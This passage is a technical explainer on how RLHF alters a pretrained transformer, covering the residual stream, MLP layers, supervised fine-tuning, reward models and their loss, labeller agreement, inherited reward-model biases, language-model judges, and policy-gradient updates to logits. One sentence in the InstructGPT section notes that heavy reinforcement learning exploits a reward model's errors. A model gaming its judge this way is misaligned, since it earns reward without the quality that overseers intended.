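# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a pretrained transformer

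## What is in a pretrained transformer before feedback training begins?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that it gives answers people prefer. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and nearly all current ones are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. RLHF starts with a transformer that has already learned to predict how a document continues by training on a large body of text. Developers train a copy of that network to score answers as people would, then change the original's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) until its answers score higher. The method became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

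Practitioners call the pretrained network the base model, and everything they do to it afterward is post-training. RLHF is one part of post-training. It keeps the same layers, at the same sizes, and changes only the numbers inside them, so a description of its effects has to begin with what those numbers do.

GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. It has about 355 million weights, 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Newer models encode word order differently and often use a more elaborate MLP layer, but they have the same parts in the same order.

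### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

A tokenizer first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "What is the capital of France?" becomes seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and its embedding matrix has a row of 1,024 numbers for each. Looking up the seven rows turns the prompt into a 7 × 1,024 array. To encode word order, GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector to each row. This vector depends only on the token's position, and GPT-2 has one for each position from 1st to 1,024th.

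These seven vectors are the beginning of the residual stream, the vector kept for each token position to which every later layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Each of the 24 layers adds twice, first from its attention part and then from its MLP part (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer):

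$$x_{\text{mid}} = x^{\ell} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Layer normalisation recentres and rescales the vector before each part reads the stream. Elhage and colleagues omit this step from their algebra because one can fold it into the neighbouring weights, up to a varying scale factor. The formulas below also omit it.

Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. GPT-2 medium has 16 attention heads per layer, and each works on 64 dimensions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot products of the query with the keys, after a softmax, give a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then takes a weighted average of what stands at those positions and adds the result to the current one:

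$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A$ determine which positions a head copies information from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what information it copies. In the example, the seventh position starts out as only the embedding of a question mark. The prediction there can depend on "capital" or "France" only if some head copies information from those words into that position.

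After the last layer the network takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, one dot product for each vocabulary token. (In GPT-2 this is the embedding matrix again.) The results are 50,257 scores, the logits $z$, and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The tokens' relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits. A token whose logit is one unit above another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole network again to get the next one.

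Because layers add their outputs to the stream and the unembedding is linear, each output contributes separately to each logit, setting aside the final normalisation. Small changes to many layers during later training can therefore add up to a large change in one token's probability. A layer's output also stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. The direct path from embedding to unembedding contributes to the logits too, and Elhage and colleagues note that it often represents word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

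### What an MLP layer adds

The MLP part treats each position separately. It consists of two matrices, and in GPT-2 medium each holds 4,096 vectors of length 1,024. Those in the first matrix are the key vectors $k_i$, those in the second the value vectors $v_i$. (They have nothing to do with the keys and values inside an attention head; the field uses the words twice.) With bias terms left out, the layer computes

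$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the residual stream matches the key. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. If the dot product is 3, the layer adds almost exactly three times the corresponding value vector to the stream, and if it is −3, the layer adds almost nothing. An MLP layer's output is therefore a sum of 4,096 fixed vectors with coefficients that depend on the input. The 24 layers together contain 98,304 key-value pairs. MLP layers also hold most of the model's weights. At width $d$, each has $8d^2$ weights and each attention layer has $4d^2$, or 8.4 million and 4.2 million in GPT-2 medium.

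One can ask of any value vector which tokens it favours. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, set this out for GPT-2 medium. If $e_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, then adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by

$$\exp\big(m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)\big)$$

The factor $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so only $m_i$ changes with the prompt. Ranking the vocabulary by $e_w \cdot v_i$ gives a rough label for the vector $v_i$. For vector 771 in layer 12, the top words are "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense".

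Training can make a token rarer in at least two ways. It can change the value vector that promotes the token, or it can leave that vector unchanged and shift the residual stream or the key so that the two match less well. The output may look identical either way, but in the second case the vector can still promote the token at full strength when an input matches its key.

Experiments are needed to show how far the labels can be trusted. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* and tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with layers as wide as GPT-2 medium's. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 passages in the training data that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. It was usually a shared last word in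 the lower layers, such as "substitutes", and more often a topic in the upper layers, such as television shows. But the 25 best matches are a narrow sample of what activates a key, and only one person judged each key.

The evidence on value vectors is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether the token that a value vector ranks highest is the one that follows in the passage that best matches its key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the match rate rose to about 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. The vectors also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the top token of the layer's summed output was not the top token of any single value vector in that layer.

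The arithmetic of keys and values is exact, but reading a single vector as a concept is an approximation that works better in later layers than in earlier ones. It is probably inexact partly because 98,304 value vectors have to share 1,024 dimensions. Researchers still use this view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula, and its title compares these vectors with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into components.

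### Why a base model continues instead of answering

All these matrices start as random numbers. Pretraining fills them by a single rule: at every position of every training document, raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a document of $T$ tokens the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A token to which the model gave probability 0.25 costs 1.39, one at 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at certainty costs nothing. The gradient at the logits is equally plain. For each token $w$ it equals $p(w)$, minus one if $w$ is the token that came next. With the right token at 0.25, a training step pushes its logit up in proportion to 0.75 and pushes every other logit down in proportion to the probability that token had. Backpropagation then passes the correction down through the layers to every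 weight that had a part in the prediction.

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. It doesn't measure whether a continuation is true or useful. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, gives the example of a question asking for the capital of France. On the web, such a question often appears in a list of quiz questions, so a base model may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering.

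In the introduction to his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a legal deadline and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, so in this case the base model already had the fact, and post-training changed the text around it. One pair of samples is weak evidence, and because Tülu 3 had been through several kinds of post-training, the difference cannot be attributed to RLHF alone.

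A base model can still answer questions through next-token prediction if the prompt makes an answer the natural next piece of text ("The capital of France is") or opens with a few worked examples. A footnote in the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* notes that better data mixtures and mid-training, an extra stage late in pretraining, are making base models more flexible.

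### Supervised fine-tuning and the chat template

The usual first step away from document continuation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example conversations with the same next-token loss. Developers normally mask the prompt, so the loss covers only the tokens of the answer and the model isn't trained to write the user's questions. They also use a lower learning rate. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, the peak rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT, thirty times lower. The RLHF Book reports an SFT rate five to eight times that of OLMo 2 for its successor, partly because that run packed more text into each batch.

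The network takes in only a flat sequence of tokens, so a chat template converts each conversation into one. In ChatML, the early OpenAI format from which many others derive, each turn consists of a special opening token, the name of the role (system, user or assistant), the message, and a special closing token. The system message carries standing instructions, such as the date or a persona. To get an answer from the model, the software ends the prompt with the opening token and the word "assistant". In the SFT data, an answer and then the closing token always follow at that point, so the fine-tuned model is most likely to continue with an answer. Generation stops when the model produces the closing token.

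Special tokens are vocabulary entries with their own embedding rows, which pretraining may never have updated. PyTorch's chat tutorial warns that the extra special tokens in Llama 3 Base are untrained, and recommends a different template for that model. SFT has to teach untrained tokens from scratch, whereas the answers use words and facts that appeared many times in pretraining.

Fine-tuning can change a base model's behavior quickly. The RLHF Book includes an exercise that fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on conversations written by people and prints samples during training. At step 0, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role markers. A few hundred steps later, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops where it should. This is a teaching exercise, not a controlled measurement, but it shows the effect of SFT alone because it uses no reward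 model or reinforcement learning.

### The three steps of RLHF, and where they stand now

SFT gives the model one answer to copy for each prompt. It can't teach the model that one of two fluent answers is better, or that an answer should be avoided. RLHF adds this information, and the standard recipe has three steps. Developers first produce a model that follows instructions, usually by SFT. They then collect human judgements of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better, and train a reward model, a transformer that outputs a single number, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started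 as. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, from 2022, instead counts pretraining as the first step and treats SFT as optional.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using a reward learned from people's choices between clips of play. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, fine-tuning GPT-2 on four text tasks, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for writing summaries in 2020. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, extended it from single tasks to instructions of all kinds and established the three-step recipe. Its datasets were small by later standards. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts them at roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

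By late 2026 RLHF is, in Lambert's words, "now just one piece of post-training", which he divides into three kinds of optimisation. SFT teaches the format and the basics of following instructions. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. DPO trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. Tülu 3 used all three in 2024, starting with about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

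The order and weight of the stages have shifted since. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) said that recipes had changed more in the last year than in the three before it. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems central to its training, and its forerunner R1-Zero skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. In 2026, several laboratories, including Xiaomi and NVIDIA, began to train separate specialists for different domains and then teach a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Other developers arrange the stages differently. Comparing a released chat model with its base therefore usually measures the combined effect of several kinds of training, and separating their effects requires checkpoints saved between the stages.

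Post-training as a whole has grown from a small final step into a major use of computing. The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million that went into pretraining its base. A chart in Lambert's talk shows post-training and reinforcement learning rising from 5 percent of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55 percent in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67 percent to 7. These figures are estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which the talk took from a news site, and those for the later quarters are projections. They do not separate RLHF from the rest of the total. Lambert attributes the growth mostly to factors other than RLHF, namely tasks that keep a model working for an hour or more and the grading and monitoring of the results.

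## How is a language model turned into a judge of answers?

To make a reward model, developers copy a language model, usually the one that SFT produced, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

### One vector in place of the vocabulary

A reward model the size of GPT-2 medium drops the unembedding matrix, about 51 million numbers, and puts in a single vector $w$ of 1,024 numbers, known as the scalar head. If $s_T$ is the final residual stream vector at the last token, the score is

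$$r = w \cdot s_T + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. All 24 layers below stay in place and start with the weights they had after SFT. The head itself starts with random numbers, so the scores mean nothing until training on comparisons begins. *Reinforcement learning* papers still describe this design as one of the two mainstream ones: *RRC* (2026) sets it beside models that write their judgement out as text.

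The score splits into parts as a logit does, with $w$ in place of a token's unembedding vector. An MLP value vector $v_i$ that is active at the last position with coefficient $m_i$ adds $m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ to the score, so the same vector that promoted certain words in the language model now raises or lowers the score.

The head reads the last position because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the answer "The capital of France is Paris.", the residual stream at "is" can contain information from the prompt and the first five words, but nothing later. A score computed there would be the same if the answer ended in "Lyon". Only the last position, normally a special end-of-text token, can contain information from the whole answer.

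Finding the last real token of an answer, where the score should be read, is a common source of bugs. A program processes many answers at once as a rectangular array and fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. If the padding is on the right, the last column holds padding in every row except the longest, so a program that reads the last column gets scores computed at padding tokens. The program doesn't crash, because those positions can still attend to the answer, but the score varies with the amount of padding and therefore with which other answers were in the batch. The program has to look up the last real token in each row instead. If the end-of-text token is also used for padding, a search for the first padding token can find the real end-of-text token, and the program then reads the score one token too early.

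Padding on the left puts every last token in the same column, but the program must then hide the padding from attention and count positions from the first real token. Mix-ups are more likely in reinforcement learning because it involves both generating text and fine-tuning. People generally pad on the left to generate and on the right to fine-tune, as a user points out in a question on Hugging Face's forum, *What is the most suitable padding strategy for PPOTrainer?* As a related precaution, the RLHF Book suggests scoring an answer only if the model produced the end-of-text token. If an answer is cut off at the length limit, the head would compute its score at a mid-answer token, a kind of position that training may never have covered.

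### From a choice to a loss

The training data contain choices, not scores. A person has seen two answers to one prompt and picked the better. To get from choices to scores, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that an item wins a comparison to its share of the two strengths. With $e^{r}$ as the strength of an answer that scores $r$, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer ($r_+$) to the rejected one ($r_-$) is

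$$P = \frac{e^{r_+}}{e^{r_+} + e^{r_-}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_+ - r_-)}} = \sigma(r_+ - r_-)$$

The first expression is the softmax again, with two scores in place of 50,257 logits. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_+}$ gives the second. Here $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, not for the activation function of an MLP layer. Training should make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, so the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

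$$L = -\log \sigma(r_+ - r_-)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that choice is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the person had picked the other answer, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. If the two scores are equal, the loss is $\log 2 = 0.69$.

The gradient of the loss is $-(1-P)$ for the chosen score and $+(1-P)$ for the rejected one. In the example, a training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each in proportion to 0.31. The step moves the head's weights $w$ along the difference between the two final residual stream vectors, and backpropagation changes the layers below so that the two vectors differ more in the direction of $w$. Once the chosen answer leads by 3 points, the push shrinks to 0.05. If a labeller marked the pair the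 wrong way round and the better answer leads by 3 points, the step pushes the scores the wrong way with a strength of 0.95, so careless labels have a large effect on training.

The loss depends only on the difference $r_+ - r_-$. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 still give a predicted preference of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37, because any constant added to both scores cancels. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since people compare answers only to the same prompt. A score of 2 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself, and a 2 on a cooking question may not mean the same quality as a 2 on a legal question. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test of reward models, found that the models it covered differed in the size and spread of their scores and that few were centred on zero. The spread does affect the loss, since doubling both scores in the example raises the difference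 to 1.6 and the predicted preference to 0.83.

Giving each answer a single number also makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If they prefer A to B with probability 0.69, and B to C with the same probability, the formula requires that they prefer A to C with probability 0.83. It can't represent a group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two where half the labellers prefer one and half prefer the other, because the difference between the numbers is zero in both cases.

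### InstructGPT's comparisons

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to help train OpenAI's InstructGPT. They chose contractors partly for their ability to spot sensitive content and their agreement with the researchers' own rankings. Four fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model came from customers of OpenAI's API, and contractors wrote the rest.

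Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt instead of comparing just two. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one sitting produced many comparisons. (The researchers dropped ties.) But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, each answer could take part in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by keeping all pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. For $K$ ranked answers to a prompt:

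$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_+ - r_-)$$

Nine answers then need only nine runs through the network, even though they form 36 pairs. A batch of 64 prompts contained up to 2,304 comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the comparisons, so before the reinforcement learning stage the team shifted all scores to make the answers written by contractors average zero.

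The contractors' instructions shaped what the reward model learned, and therefore how it scored InstructGPT's answers during training. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

The labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, who supplied no training data, agreed among themselves 77.3 percent of the time. To test whether a reward model learns only the tastes of particular people, the team split the labellers into five groups, trained on four groups' choices and tested on the fifth's. The model predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, against 72.4 percent for the labellers it had trained on, so a small part of what it learned was specific to individuals.

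The model may have had room to improve, even though it predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. A model that always predicted the majority view could beat the agreement rate between labellers, because two people disagree whenever just one of them departs from the majority. With 72.6 percent agreement among interchangeable labellers, a perfect predictor of the majority would be right about 73 percent of the time if the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs of answers, and about 84 percent if it is spread evenly. Enough reinforcement learning against an imperfect judge will exploit the judge's errors.

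The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored the outputs of a 175-billion-parameter language model. Larger reward models could reach a lower loss, but they required far more compute and trained less stably, which made them a poor starting point for the value model that PPO also needs. The paper's main text describes the reward model as a copy of the SFT model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". The team reported similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

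### What the judge inherits from its starting model

Later experiments provide further evidence that the network a reward model starts from matters. The cleanest way to test this is to train several reward models on the same preferences and vary only the starting network. Papers often call that network the base model even when it is a finished chat model, so "starting model" is the safer term.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters into reward models, using the same preference dataset for all of them and tuning the learning rate for each. At the time, half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard were built on models from Meta's Llama 3 family. But within each size class, the best alternative scored 3 to 14 percent higher than the Llama model, and models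 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 families consistently scored higher.

The same study compared stages of training within one model family. A reward model that started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench, and one that started from its Tülu 3 SFT version scored 84.2. The two were almost equal on ordinary chat, at 93.9 and 95.3. The gain came mainly from safety questions, which rose from 64.7 to 84.9, and from pairs of answers built to be hard to tell apart, which rose from 53.7 to 70.8.

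In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models and tested them on a harder benchmark, where the model must pick one good answer out of four. With the same preference data, the best reward model built from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, the best from Tülu 3 SFT scored 68.2, and the best from Meta's own chat version scored 72.8. The reward models also kept abilities from earlier training. Qwen's chat models are strong at mathematics, and a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model scored 71.6 in that subject, compared with 69.9 for one built on a Llama chat model ten times its size.

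The two studies disagree about whether training beyond SFT helps. Ahrabian and colleagues found that preference training after SFT made a model 3 to 5 percent worse as a starting point, while Malik and colleagues got 68.7 from both the DPO and the reinforcement learning versions of Tülu 3, slightly above SFT. That half-point gap, between the best of many runs, is too small to settle the disagreement. Both studies found that any post-trained start beat the purely pretrained one, whereas the InstructGPT paper reported similar results from the two kinds of start. OpenAI's team evaluated on prompts much like those in its training data, and public benchmarks may require distinctions that such prompts seldom test.

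A starting model that produces an accurate reward model can still be a poor choice for RLHF. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the Tülu 3 SFT model with 17 different reward models. Most of the decent ones raised its average on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60. Reward models built on Meta's chat version of Llama often failed to help, although they ranked near the top of the benchmark. Tülu 3 SFT and Meta's chat version were both trained from the same pretrained Llama, so sharing a base model was not enough to make a reward model useful.

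In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether reward models inherit values as well as abilities from the pretrained models they are built on. In an earlier study, members of the same team had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

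The 2026 study measured this with word lists that psychologists had compiled for agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Ten leading reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, this pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43). This comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of the starting model, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

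Two further results make the case much stronger. First, the token probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split before anyone turned the models into reward models, in both the pretrained and chat versions. Second, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the two chat versions with identical data, settings and loss. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then persisted. With samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, more data shrank the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from Llama's at the largest amount of data.

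These results concern one-word answers, apart from some similar findings with slightly longer ones in the earlier study. Preference data consist largely of full answers, so questions about the greatest thing ever are far from anything the comparisons constrain, and the starting model's influence may be unusually large there. The team also trained with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them, and this might preserve more of the starting model than full training would. They did not train language models against these judges, so it is unknown how much "Freedom" or "Love" would show in a chatbot's answers. Still, the loss offers a simple explanation for the pattern, because it corrects score differences only where the data contain comparisons, and elsewhere nothing pushes the copied layers away from what they learned in pretraining.

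### Critiques, rubrics and language-model judges

A model with a scalar head outputs only a score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such models as needing little compute to run and often performing well on material like their training data, but not explaining why one answer scores higher than another. Alternative judges keep the unembedding, so they can write explanations.

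The simplest way is to prompt an existing chat model with the question and two answers and ask which is better. This needs no training, but *RightDiff* (2026) warns that without a fixed procedure such judges are prone to stylistic shortcuts. A generative reward model is a language model trained to judge answers. It writes an assessment before giving a verdict or rating, which a program then extracts from the text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also describes a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a scalar. Rubric-based judges write explicit criteria for the prompt, then grade against them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) notes that they still need supervision, because they often depend on reference answers or on preference data to train the model that writes the rubrics.

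*RewardBench 2* allows a direct comparison. Random guessing would score 25 in every column below except the average, which also includes two domains not shown.

| Judge | Kind | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | language-model judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
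| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language-model judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | language-model judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters had the best average score, ahead of general-purpose systems that cost far more to run. Gemini led clearly in mathematics, perhaps because a judge that generates text can work through the problem before it decides, whereas a scalar model scores the answer in a single pass. Gemini was also a stronger model. The general-purpose judges date from the first half of 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how their successors would score.

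Training a model to write judgments improves its scores as a judge, though by varying amounts. *S2J* (2025) reports a score of 79.1 on the original RewardBench for a prompted Qwen2.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters, and scores between 80.1 and 88.2 for trained generative judges of the same size. However, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturated and biased towards reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4.

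Scalar and generative judges differ more sharply in speed than in accuracy. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that scalar models take under a tenth of a second per task and generative ones more than ten seconds, which matters a lot because reinforcement learning requires a grade for every sampled answer. The paper's own model offers some of the flexibility of a generative judge by checking an answer against a principle that the user supplies, as a rubric would, but it generates only one token. It scored 76.3 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers in fields such as mathematics and coding. RewardAnything-8B, a generative judge that also accepts custom principles, scored 62.6, below every scalar model in the comparison, although it did much better on another benchmark, RM-Bench. The winning model's developers ran this comparison, but the reversal between the two benchmarks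 is still a good reason not to choose a judge by one score.

Language-model judges also supply training data for scalar reward models. The Tülu 3 preference mix that Malik and colleagues used contains about 270,000 pairs, and GPT-4o, not a person, chose the better answer in each. A reward model trained on these pairs uses layers copied from another language model to predict GPT-4o's choices.

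## How does a score on an answer become a change in the weights?

The reward model outputs one number for a whole answer, and training has to turn that number into changes to the language model's weights. The answer is a series of randomly sampled tokens, and gradients can't pass through random sampling, so backpropagation alone can't run from the score back to the weights. Reinforcement learning instead estimates the gradient from samples.

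### Text generation as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. For a language model, the state is the prefix (the prompt and the tokens written so far), and the action is the next token. The policy, the rule for choosing actions, is the softmax distribution over the vocabulary. If the model picks "Paris", the next state is the old prefix with "Paris" at the end. The reward is zero until the answer is complete, when the reward model scores it.

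In games and robotics, developers usually discount rewards, counting later ones for less than earlier ones. Lambert notes that virtually all RLHF programs leave this out. The score belongs to the answer as a whole, and discounting would make early tokens count less for no good reason.

Each round of training has three steps: generating answers, estimating advantages and updating the policy (*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, 2026). The advantage of a token or an answer is how much better it did than expected.

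### From a reward to the logits

Take a single token first. If the policy gives token $a$ the probability $p(a)$, and choosing it leads to a reward $R(a)$, the expected reward is $J = \sum_a p(a) R(a)$. The weights affect $J$ only through the probabilities. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_a p(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla \log p(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log p(a)\big]$$

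The right-hand side is an average over tokens drawn from the policy. To estimate it, a training program can sample some tokens, multiply each one's log-probability gradient by the reward, and average the results. This requires the reward's value but not its gradient, so the reward can come from a separate frozen network or, in RLVR, from a program that checks the answer.

The log-probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient is a sum too:

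$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage. The hat distinguishes the advantage from the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The advantage can replace the reward because subtracting an expected value doesn't change the average gradient, as the example below shows.

The last step is to the logits. Since $\log p(a) = z_a - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, the derivative is $1 - p(a)$ for the sampled token's own logit and $-p(w)$ for every other logit. The gradient for token $w$ is therefore

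$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_w} = \hat{A}\,\big(\mathbb{1}[w = a] - p(w)\big)$$

where the bracketed indicator is one for the sampled token and zero for the rest. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the same expression, times the learning rate, as the change that one update makes to each logit. Pretraining uses the same rule, except that there the document supplies the token and the push always has full strength. In reinforcement learning the model supplies the token, and the advantage scales the push and can reverse it. DPO's gradient contains the same factor, according to a derivation in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026).

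Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy draws the second, with an advantage of +1. The gradient with respect to the logits is $(-0.7, +0.8, -0.1)$. A step of size 0.5, taken directly on the logits, changes them by $-0.35$, $+0.40$ and $-0.05$, and the new probabilities are about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.11. The third token became slightly more likely even though its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell much further.

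With an advantage of −1, the signs flip, and the same step gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11 and 0.09. The first token, already the most likely, gains all the probability that the other two lose. Penalising an unlikely token thus tends to concentrate probability on whichever token was most likely before the step.

Now suppose that every token earns a reward of 1. Weighting the three possible gradients by how often the policy draws each token gives

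$$0.7\,(0.3, -0.2, -0.1) + 0.2\,(-0.7, 0.8, -0.1) + 0.1\,(-0.7, -0.2, 0.9) = (0, 0, 0)$$

A constant reward has no effect on the logits on average, though any single draw still pushes them. Subtracting a number from the reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the number doesn't depend on the token drawn. Such a number is called a baseline. Reward model scores contain an arbitrary constant, so a baseline can matter a lot. If every answer to a prompt scored near 100, the raw rewards would push every sampled token up hard, and the errors would take thousands of draws to cancel. Subtracting 100 removes most of that noise.

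The cancellation works only if the tokens are sampled from the same distribution whose gradient is computed. Large training systems break this condition slightly because they generate text and compute gradients with different programs, which can assign different probabilities even with identical weights. If the generating program used 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the example, a constant advantage of 1 would push the logits by $(-0.1, +0.1, 0)$ on average, regardless of how good the answers were. Lambert describes a 2026 correction called score centering, which subtracts this expected push. He says many leading laboratories have quietly reported using it.

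### Back through the layers

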